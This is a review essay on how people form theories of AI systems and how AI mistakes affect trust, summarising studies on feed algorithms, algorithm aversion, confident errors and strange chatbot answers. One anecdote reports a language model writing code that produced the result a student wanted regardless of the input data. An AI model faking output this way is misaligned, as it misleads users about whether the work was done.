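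Participants had more trouble finding the right theory than applying it. Only 133 of the 1,250 described their algorithm correctly or nearly so, and 125 of those 133 had one of the five algorithms that met all three conditions. Participants whose description was completely correct got 97.5% of their predictions right, compared with 55% for those whose description was completely wrong.

### What people assume when no theory fits

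When participants could not find the real rule, they fell back on familiar features. Among those whose algorithm ignored engagement, 44% thought it used likes, reposts, replies or views. Smaller groups wrongly named the time of posting (19%), partisan leaning (17%) or controversy (6%). About half of the incorrect theories used a single feature.

The instructions may have inflated the first two figures. Before participants saw a feed, they answered a question about whether "engagement and time posted" could affect the order, and learned that both could. The instructions for studying the feed then mentioned both again. Participants needed to know what the algorithm could use, but these mentions made those features easier to think of.

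More than 50 people added features to their first theory after a practice question contradicted it. One person started with the time of posting, got a few answers wrong, and ended up with a mixture of time, replies, reposts and likes. Such theories rarely specified how the features combined, so almost any ranking could fit them, which made them hard to disprove and of little use for prediction.

Users who believe a feature is irrelevant can fail to notice that it caused a failure, because people are unlikely to look for a cause they have already ruled out. For example, if a chatbot recommends less care because of typos in a patient's message, the patient will probably suspect their description of the symptoms before their spelling.

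### Are the three conditions necessary and sufficient?

Popowski and colleagues propose that people can accurately predict an algorithm if it meets all three conditions, and that they cannot if it fails any of them.

The researchers' own results count against a strict reading of "necessary". In an earlier version of the experiment, participants did significantly better than chance at predicting an algorithm that ranked posts by the ratio of likes to views, although the researchers had classified it as not compact. Many participants were using unrelated theories that happened to give the same answers as the algorithm. Accuracy fell in a follow-up study with posts chosen so that the answers would differ. The researchers dropped this algorithm from the main experiment, partly because it was unclear whether a combination of two features was compact.

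Similar coincidences remained in the main experiment. One participant put the shorter post first and got 87% right, although the algorithm used likes, reposts and views. Two people scored almost perfectly by ranking posts of certain ages lower, although their algorithm counted first-person pronouns. Overall, 8% of participants scored 80% or more with a theory that matched the real rule weakly or not at all. The follow-up study supports the researchers' explanation of these cases, but features are correlated outside the laboratory too, so users there can also predict well for the wrong reason.

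The evidence that the conditions are sufficient comes from five algorithms, and the one that ranked posts by writing quality is a weak test. Few participants assigned to it fully identified its rule. Their predictions may have been accurate because ranking by writing quality agrees with ranking by lack of toxicity for 85% of pairs, so someone who thought the algorithm pushed abusive posts down could do well. The task was also easier than real use, because each pair contained one post from the top eighth of the ranking and one from the bottom eighth.

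A deeper problem is that the researchers decided for themselves which algorithms met each condition. They justified every decision, but they did not measure availability separately, for example by asking other people to list the features they would expect an algorithm to use. Without such a measure, researchers could easily explain any unexpected result by reclassifying the algorithm. Algorithms can also meet the conditions to different degrees. For example, randomly swapping some posts made the ranking by likes harder to predict, but participants still scored above 60%.

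The experiment better supports the narrower claim that people seldom discover the real rule quickly unless all three conditions hold. Of the roughly 1,000 participants whose algorithm failed at least one condition, only eight came close. The researchers acknowledge that the study covered a single session, political posts and algorithms that never changed. Users of real platforms have months to learn, but the algorithms change in that time.

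### Learning where a system errs

A user can know what a system usually does without knowing when it will be wrong. A system's error boundary separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) examines how users' mental models affect how well people and AI systems perform together. Popowski and colleagues cite it when they warn that changing a model can make its error boundary less coherent.

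A simple error boundary is easier to learn partly because each error has fewer possible explanations. Suppose a user can describe each photograph by ten yes-or-no features, such as whether there is snow or whether the animal wears a collar, and each feature is present in half of the photographs. After the user sees one error, there are ten possible explanations if the program errs whenever one particular feature has a certain value, 45 if it errs only when two features have certain values together, and 120 if it takes three. The user also waits longer for each new clue, because errors occur in half of all photographs when the error depends on one feature, a quarter when it depends on two and an eighth when it depends on three.

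Users can also work out what a program responds to more easily when its errors are consistent. If a program fails every time a confusing feature appears, a single correct answer on a snowy photograph of a husky disproves the theory that snow is the problem. When the feature causes errors only sometimes, one correct answer doesn't rule out snow, so the user needs many examples to tell a real pattern from a coincidence.

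A more accurate model can be harder to work with if its errors are scattered. Popowski and colleagues cite research in which people did better with models whose abilities were consistent and easy to grasp, even when those models were wrong more often. But a simple pattern of errors is not enough if users don't think of the feature behind it. Users of the wolf program, for example, won't work out that it responds to snow if they never think of the background.

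### Folk theories of chatbots

Chatbots give users more material for theories than a feed does, because they answer questions and write like people. Lin groups common beliefs about language models into six misconceptions: that they are just autocomplete, that they produce the average of the internet, that they only repeat memorised text, that they remember everything about the user or nothing, that their safety training is a removable filter, and that they either think like humans or understand nothing. Lin finds some truth in each. The analysis is conceptual and does not measure how many users hold each belief.

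The misconception about memory affects what users consider relevant. A model's weights do not change during a conversation, but the model can use earlier messages that are still in the text it is processing, and some products store notes about the user separately. Someone who thinks that a chatbot remembers nothing will assume that last month's conversation cannot affect today's answer, but they may be wrong if the product has stored notes from that conversation. Lin also cites user studies in which people confused generating text with searching for it, which would lead them to expect an answer to depend on the contents of some source.

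Users also form theories by comparing AI systems with people. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative chatbot behaviour, participants attributed human-like reasoning to the system even though they recognised that it was statistical. Their theories also influenced whether they blamed the model, its designers or themselves. In a related habit, known as human projection, people tend to expect an AI system to find the same things difficult as a person would.

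The way others describe a chatbot also affects these beliefs. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025), people watched videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The companion presentation changed which mental capacities people thought the models had.

A user's theory can also determine how they interpret a failure. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes research by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro on nonsensical chatbot answers. People with a background in computer science or long experience of language models treated a strange answer as a routine machine error and carried on. Novices thought the model had produced it of its own accord, found it uncanny or frightening, and took it as a reason to fear AI in general.

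### Keeping a theory despite contrary evidence

Users with long experience do not always settle on one consistent theory. For *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate students in mid-2025, 35 of whom used language models. Twenty switched between treating the model as a tool and as something like a person. One called it "just a mathematical framework" that could not be trusted, but also referred to it as "he", thanked it, and felt bad about being rude when it misunderstood. The student knew that politeness did not improve the answers. The researchers think the technical view kept this student's expectations realistic, while treating the model like a person made correcting it more bearable.

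Viana and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people who saw a machine as a social actor capable of mistakes forgave its errors. They infer that such users can keep a mental model despite evidence that should make them reconsider the tool's reliability. This is plausible, but it comes from their literature review, and their own interviews did not test whether people kept a theory when shown evidence against it.

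Some of the students changed their minds. One had relied on ChatGPT for statistical programming and then found that a graph stayed the same whatever data went into it. The model had written a function that generated the result the student wanted. After this and another failure, the student went back to checking documentation and programming forums first and used the model as a last resort.

People can also keep a theory because it is useful. *Quartz* describes a 1986 study of home thermostats, in which some people wrongly thought of the dial as a tap that let out more heat the further they turned it. In some cases they used less energy than people with the more accurate theory. Users may keep a wrong theory of an AI system for a similar reason, until the theory misleads them.

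### The missing measurement of trust

Studies of folk theories rarely measure what happens to trust when a failure contradicts a user's theory. The card-sorting interviews recorded how readily people changed their theories. In the feed-ranking experiment, the practice questions contradicted many theories, but participants rated their confidence in their own predictions, not their trust in the algorithm.

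Eslami and colleagues came closest on social media. They showed participants that the feed did not work as they had thought, then contacted them again two to six months later. Of the 30 who replied, 24 were at least as satisfied with the feed as before, and six were less satisfied. A few of those six said they trusted it less because it might be hiding posts they wanted to see. One participant stopped using Facebook and described feeling lied to. But the researchers asked about satisfaction, and trust came up only in the comments. They also had no comparison group that experienced an ordinary error, and a hidden filter may offend people both by seeming dishonest and by using the wrong features.

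Of the 36 graduate students, 25 described losing trust in language models, and 22 had stopped using them for particular tasks. The failures behind these changes included invented references, misunderstood requests and advice to sterilise live frogs with ethanol, which would have killed them. The interviews did not separate failures that students could explain by the task's difficulty from those they attributed to something irrelevant in the prompt, so they cannot show whether the second kind reduces trust more.

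## How much trust does an ordinary AI mistake cost?

An ordinary AI mistake can reduce trust too little to measure, or so much that people switch to a worse forecaster. The loss depends heavily on what users expected and how confident the system seemed. Psychologists call the stronger reaction algorithm aversion, where people avoid an algorithm in favour of a person, typically after seeing the algorithm err, even when it performs better than the person. To support the central hypothesis, an irrelevant-feature failure would have to reduce trust more than an ordinary mistake does.

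### Betting on a model or a person

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies in which people bet on forecasts by either a statistical model or a person. In three, participants played the role of business school admissions officers. They received eight facts about a real past applicant, such as test scores, work experience and parents' education, and predicted the applicant's percentile among classmates on a measure of later success. In the other two, they ranked American states by number of departing airline passengers, using facts such as population and number of major airports. The models used the same facts.

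Four of the studies randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group saw how a person's practice forecasts turned out, another saw how the model's turned out, a third saw both, and a control group skipped this stage. The remaining study showed everyone both sets of forecasts. Studies about applicants used 15 practice forecasts, and those about states used ten. Participants made the human forecasts themselves in every study except the last, which used forecasts from someone who had taken part in the first.

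Participants then chose whose forecasts would determine their bonus. In the first study, they made ten new forecasts and earned $1 for each one within five percentiles of the truth. In the airline studies, a single forecast earned $1 if it was exactly right and 15 cents less for each rank it was off.

The model's forecasts were more accurate than people's in all five studies. People's errors were 15 to 29% larger than the model's for applicants and 90 to 97% larger for states. Yet in all four studies that varied what participants saw, those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it. Seeing a person's worse forecasts did not significantly reduce the number who chose the person. *Reproducing the original findings*, a set of course notes that reanalyses the original data, reports the choices in the largest study, which had 1,036 participants and used the airline task.

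| Practice forecasts that participants saw | Chose the model | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 145 of 267 | 54% |
| Their own | 157 of 261 | 60% |
| The model's | 111 of 253 | 44% |
| Both | 106 of 255 | 42% |

Overall, 57% of participants who had not seen the model's forecasts chose it, compared with 43% of those who had. The effect was stronger in the first business-school study, where the published statistics imply a correlation of 0.38 between seeing both sets of forecasts and rejecting the model. The implied correlations were 0.12 and 0.15 in the two airline studies, where the model's advantage was much larger. Most participants who saw both sets also saw the model do better. They were still less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform, although in the smaller airline study this difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.11).

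### How much of the lost trust was deserved?

Much of the trust the model lost was unwarranted, and even participants who had seen its errors still overestimated its accuracy. In the first study, the control group guessed that 47% of the model's forecasts would fall within five percentiles of the truth, while participants who had watched only the model guessed 28%. The true figure was about 18%, since the model would have earned an average of $1.78 from ten forecasts worth $1 each. In the large airline study, the control group expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right. Those who had watched it expected about 15, and the actual number was six.

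Participants went wrong when they chose whose forecasts to bet on. In the first study, those who had seen both sets of forecasts expected the model to come within five percentiles of the actual result more often than they would (37% against 32%). But across the studies, people who had seen the model perform mostly bet on the human forecaster, even when they said they were equally confident in both. A questionnaire would have missed much of this loss of trust.

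The choice also depended on people's confidence in their own ability. When the researchers made the bonus easier to win by accepting any forecast within 20 percentiles, participants became more confident in themselves and chose the model less often, though their confidence in the model stayed about the same. A drop in reliance after an error can therefore reflect users' opinion of the alternative as well as their opinion of the AI.

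### The perfect automation schema

One explanation for algorithm aversion is that people expect machines to make no mistakes. Dzindolet and other psychologists who studied automated decision aids called this expectation the perfect automation schema. People notice and remember a machine's error because it contradicts this expectation, whereas they already expect colleagues to make mistakes.

A small calculation shows why this predicts a steep fall after the first mistake. Suppose a user thinks there is a 90% chance that a machine works properly and a 10% chance that it is broken. A working machine errs once in 100 cases, and a broken one errs in half of them. The user thinks about a human adviser in the same way, except that a competent adviser errs once in five cases. After one mistake by each, the user's beliefs should change as follows:

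- The odds that the machine works fall from 9 to 1 to 9 × (0.01 / 0.5) = 0.18 to 1, a probability of about 15%.
- The odds that the adviser is competent fall from 9 to 1 to 9 × (0.2 / 0.5) = 3.6 to 1, a probability of about 78%.

After the same mistake by each, the accuracy the user expects drops from 94% to 57% for the machine but only from 77% to 73% for the human adviser, so the machine now looks worse. The user has reasoned correctly, but from a false belief that a working machine hardly ever makes mistakes.

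The forecasting studies support a weaker version of the schema. Participants expected far too much of the model, but even the control group expected it to get 20 of the 50 states at least slightly wrong. In the smaller airline study, participants who had seen the model perform rated it about as good as they had expected, which makes it unlikely that its performance shocked them. Dietvorst and colleagues also tested whether people choose a person because they think a person is more likely to be exactly right. In every group, participants thought the model was more likely to be exactly right.

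### The belief that algorithms cannot learn

People may also give up on an algorithm because they expect it to repeat its mistakes. Participants in the forecasting studies rated people as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. *How to overcome algorithm aversion* (Reich, Kaju and Maglio, 2022) examined this belief in seven preregistered studies.

In one study, 200 people read that either a psychologist or an algorithm had judged personality traits correctly 80% of the time. They trusted the psychologist slightly more (4.99 against 4.62 on a seven-point scale) and rated the psychologist much more able to learn from mistakes (5.77 against 4.48). In the next study, some participants saw the same record broken down by period, with accuracy rising from 60% to 70% to 80% over a year. This raised trust in the algorithm from 4.48 to 5.00, level with the psychologist,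 whose score did not change.

In another study, 300 people chose between a psychologist and an algorithm for a personality evaluation, with a chance to win $1 if they picked the more accurate one. Participants saw no track record for the psychologist in any condition.

| What people read about the algorithm | Chose the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.7% |
| 80% correct, 20% incorrect | 50.5% |
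| The record improving to 80% | 66.3% |

An algorithm's name alone could affect how many people relied on it. When people could judge the quality of an artwork themselves or leave it to an "algorithm", 43.6% left it to the algorithm, compared with 66.7% when the researchers called it a "machine learning algorithm". *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) found a similar effect of a "learning" label across five studies with 1,167 people, who made financial or medical decisions for real incentives.

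These results make it likely that beliefs about learning contribute to the aversion, but they do not establish how much. People may have chosen the algorithm with an improving record because they expected it to exceed 80% accuracy soon. The term "machine learning" may also just sound more advanced. The belief that algorithms don't learn from their mistakes is also sometimes correct. For example, a chatbot may repeat a mistake a month after a user corrects it.

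The participants also never experienced an error; they only read a percentage. Learning that the algorithm was wrong in one case out of five nearly doubled the share who chose it. Knowing that a system makes errors can evidently lead users to rely on it more, if they had assumed it made even more of them.

### When people prefer algorithms

Other research finds that people often follow an algorithm's advice more readily than a person's. This pattern, known as algorithm appreciation, is compatible with algorithm aversion. In the large airline study, a small majority of people who had not seen the model perform preferred to rely on it rather than on themselves, and the aversion appeared after people saw its results.

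Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, examine when people prefer AI in general. One covers more than 160 studies and over 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan. It found that people favour AI when they think it is more capable than a person and the task does not call for personal treatment, as in forecasting a product's sales. MIT's *How we really judge AI* reports that people prefer a human if either condition is not met.

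Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation (d = −0.21). With a gap of that size, a randomly chosen response to a human would be more favourable than a randomly chosen response to an AI about 56% of the time. Zehnle and colleagues argue that the aversion depends strongly on context and often results from how researchers study it. Both meta-analyses concern whether people want to use AI in the first place, so neither estimates how much trust people lose on average after a mistake.

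In *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) held the mistake constant. In their first study, 594 people read about a test in which either an admissions officer or a computer program had to pick out the 30 students in a group of 100 who would fail to graduate. In both versions, the test-taker missed 16 of the 30. Some participants read that colleges had long relied on officers for this work, and others read that colleges had long relied on programs.

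When officers were the convention, participants judged the program's errors more harshly than the officer's. When programs were the convention, the difference shrank or disappeared in both this study and a second one about checking loudspeakers. Participants even became biased against the human who had erred when recommending whom to use in future. People may therefore judge AI errors more harshly partly because AI is usually the less established option. However, ten years of widespread use also suggests that a method works, so participants may have been responding to apparent reliability rather than convention.

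Direct experience can also raise reliance, as Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, found with 1,511 participants. Each participant estimated how likely couples were to want a second date after speed dating, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. Half of the experimental conditions also revealed what had actually happened. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

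weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Someone who starts at 40%, sees an AI estimate of 80% and settles on 60% has a weight of 0.5. A weight of zero means ignoring the advice, and a negative weight means moving away from it.

Participants who learned the outcomes gave the AI's advice more weight overall, even though they could see its mistakes. But in an exploratory analysis, when people had followed advice that turned out worse than their own first estimate, they trusted the AI less on later couples and often moved in the opposite direction. Unlike the people betting on business-school applicants, these participants could partly follow the advice and reconsider with each couple, which may have made errors easier to tolerate.

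### How slowly trust recovers

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) used a betting game to study trust over a longer series of answers. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an answer and a confidence score from a simulated AI. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could look up the answers. Participants decided whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that decision, and then learned the truth.

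For the control group, the AI was right about 70% of the time and was generally more confident when right (45 to 85%) than when wrong (20 to 55%). Another group saw ten such answers, then five wrong answers with confidence of 70 to 100%, then 45 more like the first ten. After those five, this group bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the control group, and correctly judged whether the AI was right 78% of the time, compared with 89%. Correct answers given with low confidence did less damage.

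The researchers then varied the number of confident errors.

| Confident errors | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 cents | 6.8 cents |
| 1 | 6.2 cents | 6.4 cents |
| 3 | 5.9 cents | 5.9 cents |
| 5 | 5.4 cents | 5.3 cents |
| 7 | 5.5 cents | 5.5 cents |
| 9 | 5.6 cents | 5.8 cents |

A single confident error had no statistically reliable effect on bets (p = 0.24). Three errors reliably lowered bets, and the drop levelled off beyond five. Bets then hardly recovered, even though the AI had returned to its earlier behaviour for at least 40 questions.

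The control group saw about 18 wrong answers, more than three times as many as the five that did such lasting damage, yet its bets rose as the game went on. Errors that the AI had signalled with low confidence seem to have reduced trust little, if at all. Under the perfect automation schema, trust should drop sharply after the first error, but these participants had probably seen about three errors in the first ten answers, so they would already have lost any belief that the AI was perfect.

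The bets measure trust imperfectly, because people bet on their own verdict on the AI's answer and could win by correctly calling it wrong. A low bet shows that someone is unsure whether the AI is right, which is not quite the same as being unwilling to depend on it. The confident errors damaged participants' mental model of when to believe the AI.

### Late errors and severe errors

How much a single mistake lowers trust also depends on when it happens. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 people to act as military operators or social media moderators and review 14 images that an AI had classified. For most groups, the AI wrongly flagged one harmless image as dangerous. The mistake came first, last or somewhere in between, and an earlier group of raters had judged it either severe or minor.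 Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 after the final image.

Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe mistake came last. It was 3.35 when a minor mistake came last. In the military setting, a severe last mistake lowered trust by about 0.85 points compared with no mistake, while a minor one left trust about the same. In the social media setting, no difference between groups was statistically significant.

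These results are less precise than they look. The 364 participants were split into 16 groups of about 23, so a modest loss of trust could easily have gone undetected. When Freel and colleagues left out the groups that saw no mistake, the combined effect of timing and severity was no longer significant (p = 0.08). A late mistake is also the freshest in memory when people give their rating, and it leaves no time for correct answers to restore trust. One participant whose AI got the first image wrong initially thought it was a bad tool, but changed their mind as it got the rest right.

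Two experiments from 2026 found that an AI gains little trust by helping to correct a person's mistake, but they did not test how much trust it loses through its own mistakes. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned a course schedule with a human adviser, who in some conditions failed to notice an invalid choice. Trust in the adviser fell, but trust in the AI assistant that helped correct the mistake stayed fairly stable. A medical version by Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in which 166 people watched a technician perform an ultrasound scan, had a similar result.

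### Experiments that leave out the cause

Most of these experiments vary whether, when or how often a system errs, or what people believe about it, but not what caused the error. The business-school model used eight facts, including parents' education. If participants had learned that the model overrated an applicant because of a parent's degree, some might have thought the degree irrelevant and lost more trust than those who blamed the error on the difficulty of predicting a career. But participants saw only the forecast and the true result. In the betting game, a preset random process decided which answers were wrong, so there was no cause to find.

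A comparison between ordinary errors and irrelevant-feature failures would need to hold severity, timing and stated confidence constant, because each can change trust regardless of what caused the error. Researchers could adapt the betting game by showing two groups the same five confident errors at the same point in the series. They would tell one group that the questions had been ambiguous and the other that the AI had responded to the questions' typeface. Both groups need an explanation because being given one can itself affect trust. Any difference in their bets would then be much easier to attribute to the cause of the errors.

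## Do mistakes that no person would make cost more trust?

Mistakes that no person would make probably reduce trust more than understandable ones, but the evidence is stronger for what users believe about a system than for what they will pay to use it. Most of the relevant experiments compare errors on cases that people find easy with errors on cases they find hard. One experiment, with a parenting chatbot, comes closer to the question by comparing strange answers with less strange ones. Participants in these experiments aren't told that an irrelevant feature caused the errors, so the results are only indirect evidence for the central hypothesis.

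### An aid that missed easy targets

In 2006, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson reported two experiments in which people searched for targets with the help of an automated aid. In the first, the aid missed targets on easy trials for some participants and on difficult trials for others. Those whose aid failed on easy trials trusted it less on difficult trials and disagreed with it more often there. Their distrust was misplaced, because an aid that misses only easy targets is more reliable on difficult ones. These participants also became more willing to report a target on weak evidence, and they performed worse overall.

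In the second experiment, the aid erred either only on difficult trials or on both difficult and easy ones. It missed targets for some participants and raised false alarms for others. Errors on easy trials again led to more mistrust, and it made little difference whether they were misses or false alarms.

Both comparisons depend on the aid making the same number of errors in each group. This matters most in the second experiment, where one aid erred on an additional kind of trial. If that aid also made more errors in total, some of the lost trust would reflect its lower accuracy. Even with equal error rates, the errors might not be equally noticeable, because people can see for themselves that an aid has missed an obvious target but may never notice that it missed a faint one.

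*Easy* can also mean easy for a particular person on a particular case. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) measured this. Participants viewed a series of images, then completed 40 trials in which they told a target image from a distractor. On each trial they answered alone, received an automated recommendation, answered again and rated their trust. Wrong recommendations lowered trust only marginally more when participants had already answered correctly on their own. The evidence was clearer that wrong recommendations lowered trust more when the participant's final answer was wrong. A fair test of whether easy errors lower trust more therefore also has to hold the consequences of the errors constant.

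### Mistakes that people overlook

The results of *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, 2022) show that unnoticed errors can explain much of the apparent difference between easy and hard mistakes. The researchers took sentences from people's descriptions of a jacket or laptop they wanted to buy, and asked 54 people which product each sentence described. Everyone could tell that a sentence about pockets and a hood meant a jacket, but people could only guess what "I am going to buy a new cheap one" referred to.

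Of the 225 participants in the main experiment, 135 saw the three classifiers relevant here. Each read 30 labelled sentences, ten easy, ten difficult and ten impossible, and said whether they agreed with each label. Each classifier got eight labels wrong, so all three were 73% accurate. The mistakes were on easy sentences for one group of 45 people, on difficult sentences for another, and on impossible sentences for the third. Participants received no feedback. At the end, they estimated how many labels had been correct and rated the classifier from 1 to 7.

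| Where the eight mistakes fell | Labels participants agreed with | Estimated accuracy | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy sentences | 64% | 66% | 5.29 |
| Difficult sentences | 79% | 73% | 5.49 |
| Impossible sentences | 86% | 78% | 5.87 |

All three differences in estimated accuracy were statistically significant. The ratings followed the same order, though the first two were too close to tell apart.

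This may be because participants noticed more of the easy mistakes, rather than because they punished them more severely. They disagreed with almost all the wrong labels on easy sentences but accepted more than half of those on impossible ones. Several explained that they went along with the label when they were in doubt.

The table also allows a rough test of whether the mistakes people noticed counted for more when the sentences were easy. Participants who saw mistakes on easy sentences rejected about 11 of the 30 labels and later estimated that about ten were wrong. Those who saw mistakes on impossible sentences rejected about four and estimated that six or seven were wrong. If obvious mistakes were especially memorable, the first group should have overestimated the number of errors, but its estimate was slightly lower than the number of labels it had rejected.

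Unclear cases lowered estimates of the classifier's accuracy even when it made no mistakes. The two remaining groups saw only correct labels. The group that saw the same mixture of sentences put the accuracy at 82%, while the group that saw only easy sentences put it at 95%.

Papenmeier and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that users misjudge a system's accuracy, but it doesn't show that they react to an AI's easy mistakes in any special way. The researchers did not ask about trust and, to avoid influencing participants, did not reveal whether a person or a machine had chosen the labels.

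### Projecting human difficulty onto ChatGPT

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) avoided the problem of unnoticed errors by telling participants whether an answer was right. They used 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and defined a problem's difficulty as the percentage of adults who got it wrong. The version of ChatGPT available in August 2023 solved 82% of the problems, and it failed about as often on those people found easy as on those they found hard.

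The researchers asked 911 people to estimate the chance that ChatGPT had solved particular problems, and 222 others to do the same for a randomly chosen person. Participants earned more for accurate estimates. They expected ChatGPT to solve about 90% of the easiest problems but only 65% of the hardest, which is an example of human projection. They expected a steeper drop for people, from about 85% to 30%, probably in part because they thought ChatGPT was better at mathematics in general.

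The next stage tested what people learn from a single result. Participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved one of the hardest problems. They then saw its answer to a different problem, which was either very easy or very hard for people, learned whether that answer was right, and gave a new estimate for the first problem. *Human learning about AI performance* (Raux, 2023), a registration filed the day before the experiment began, predicted that estimates would end up lower after a mistake on an easy problem than after one on a hard problem, and higher after a success on a hard problem than after one on an easy problem. These predictions came from a formal model in which a mistake on an easy problem is stronger evidence of low ability.

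Both predictions held. The effect sizes are the researchers' estimates multiplied by the difference in difficulty between the easy and hard problems.

| Whose result participants saw | Extra fall after an easy mistake rather than a hard one | Extra rise after a hard success rather than an easy one |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 5 percentage points | 13 percentage points |
| A randomly chosen person | 11 percentage points | 16 percentage points |

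An easy mistake therefore damaged trust more, but the extra damage was modest, and it was smaller for ChatGPT than for a person. Only 231 people judged a human in this part of the experiment, so the gap between ChatGPT and a person could be due to chance. Still, there is no evidence here that people hold easy mistakes against machines more than against each other. They seem to judge AI by a weaker version of a rule that works for people.

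The experiment may understate the effect of easy mistakes. Participants always estimated performance on a very hard problem, because their expectations for easy ones were already close to 100%. Someone who sees ChatGPT fail at simple subtraction may doubt its subtraction more than its calculus. More people also failed a comprehension check after seeing mistakes than after seeing successes, and the researchers recruited replacements, so the people who remained in the groups that saw mistakes may have been unusually attentive. Finally, the experiment measured expected performance, which contributes to trust but doesn't include a willingness to depend on the system.

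### Equally useless answers from a parenting chatbot

In their second test, Dreyfuss and Raux measured trust itself, using real conversations with Dewey, a chatbot on ParentData.org. Dewey compares a parent's question with a list of prepared questions and displays the answer to the closest match. The site's staff have already checked the answers, so when Dewey fails, the parent usually gets sensible advice about something else.

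The researchers looked for pairs of conversations in which two parents had asked the same thing and received equally useless answers, one stranger than the other. They labelled about 2,200 conversations by hand and found around 40 candidate pairs. One group of parents then rated how useful each answer was, from 1 to 5, and another estimated the chance that a reasonable human would misunderstand the question in the same way. Five pairs met the researchers' criteria. The second group's median estimates are in brackets.

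| What the parent wanted to know | Subject of the less reasonable answer | Subject of the more reasonable answer |
|---|---|---|
| The best car seat | Choosing a brand of baby food (0.5%) | Where to install a car seat (13%) |
| Whether chicken salad is safe in pregnancy | Chicken liver (3%) | Salad (23%) |
| The risk to a fetus when the mother has COVID | Babies born at 37 weeks (6%) | COVID and fertility (19%) |
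| Whether a baby with COVID will be all right | COVID vaccines for infants (10%) | COVID in pregnancy (20%) |
| How soon to get pregnant after giving birth | Timing sex around ovulation (12%) | When to resume sex after birth (24.5%) |

The experiment had 905 participants, all of whom were parents, expecting a child or trying to conceive. Everyone saw three good answers followed by two useless ones. The useless answers came from the less reasonable column for 454 people and from the more reasonable column for 451. After each answer, participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and estimated the chance that the chatbot would answer a random parenting question correctly.

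Trust fell in both groups, but the fall was 75% larger among people who saw the less reasonable answers. Their fall in expected accuracy was 80% larger. After the first useless answer, they already rated their trust about 0.76 points lower than the other group and expected the chatbot to be right about 14 percentage points less often.

At the end, participants could choose a link to the chatbot or to a collection of parenting articles. Of those who had seen the less reasonable answers, 39% chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others (p = 0.005). Over the next three weeks, only 1.3% of the first group (about six people) and 3.3% of the second (about 15) asked the chatbot a question. This difference was statistically significant (p = 0.045), but because so few people were involved, it is much less certain than the difference in link choice. The researchers also identified users by their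 internet addresses, so they would have missed people who switched to another network.

The less reasonable answers may also have been slightly less useful. They had the lower average usefulness rating in all five pairs, with overall averages of about 1.8 versus 2.1 out of 5. None of the differences was statistically significant by itself, but only about 26 parents rated each conversation, so the tests could easily have missed a small difference. The researchers still found an effect on link choice after adjusting for usefulness, and a gap of 0.3 points seems too small to explain most of the additional loss of trust.

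Parents thought few people would make the mistakes in even the more reasonable answers, so the experiment compared errors that were all strange to some degree. Comparing strange errors with ordinary ones might have produced a larger difference.

The pairs also suggest that small differences in wording changed Dewey's answers. "What's the best car seat to buy?" led to the advice on baby food, while "Which is the best car seat" led to the advice on installation. A parent who saw both answers could reasonably blame the wording, which most people would consider irrelevant when the meaning is the same. But participants saw only one conversation from any pair, so they could not discover this. Some may have guessed that the word "chicken" had led the system from salad to liver, but the researchers did not ask for such theories. The result shows that people lose more trust after a stranger answer,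 whatever they think caused it.

### Bidding for a diagram tool

Anthis and colleagues expected to find a similar effect on what people would pay to use an AI tool. In their experiment, 577 American adults watched a tool attempt ten simple diagrams of three to seven connected boxes each. The tool failed on one, three or five of them. In half of the conditions it failed on the simplest diagrams, and in the other half on the most complex. Participants earned 10 cents for each result they predicted correctly, and afterwards saw a summary that included the error rate.

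They then bid on the chance to use the tool for new diagrams, which earned them 50 cents whenever it produced the right one. For each diagram, the computer drew a random price. Participants who bid at least that much used the tool and paid the random price rather than their bid. Under this rule, people do best by bidding exactly what they think the chance is worth. Someone who is indifferent to risk and expects the tool to succeed half the time should bid 25 cents.

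| What participants saw | Average bid |
|---|---|
| One error | 27 cents |
| Three errors | 24 cents |
| Five errors | 21 cents |
| Errors on the simplest diagrams | 23 cents |
| Errors on the most complex diagrams | 25 cents |

More errors reliably lowered bids, but whether the errors were on easy or hard cases did not reliably affect them. The difference was about 1 cent before rounding (p = 0.16), and it was no larger when the tool had made several errors.

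This result doesn't rule out a modest effect. The researchers designed the study to detect a difference of about 5 cents, but two additional errors lowered bids by only 2 or 3 cents. The margin of error around the 1-cent difference is wide enough that an easy error could matter as much as two additional errors.

Bids were also an imprecise measure of what people had learned. A tool that succeeds nine times in ten is worth 45 cents per attempt and one that succeeds five times in ten is worth 25 cents, but bids fell by only 6 cents between the two. Participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so a low bid might reflect doubts about their own prompts as well as about the AI.

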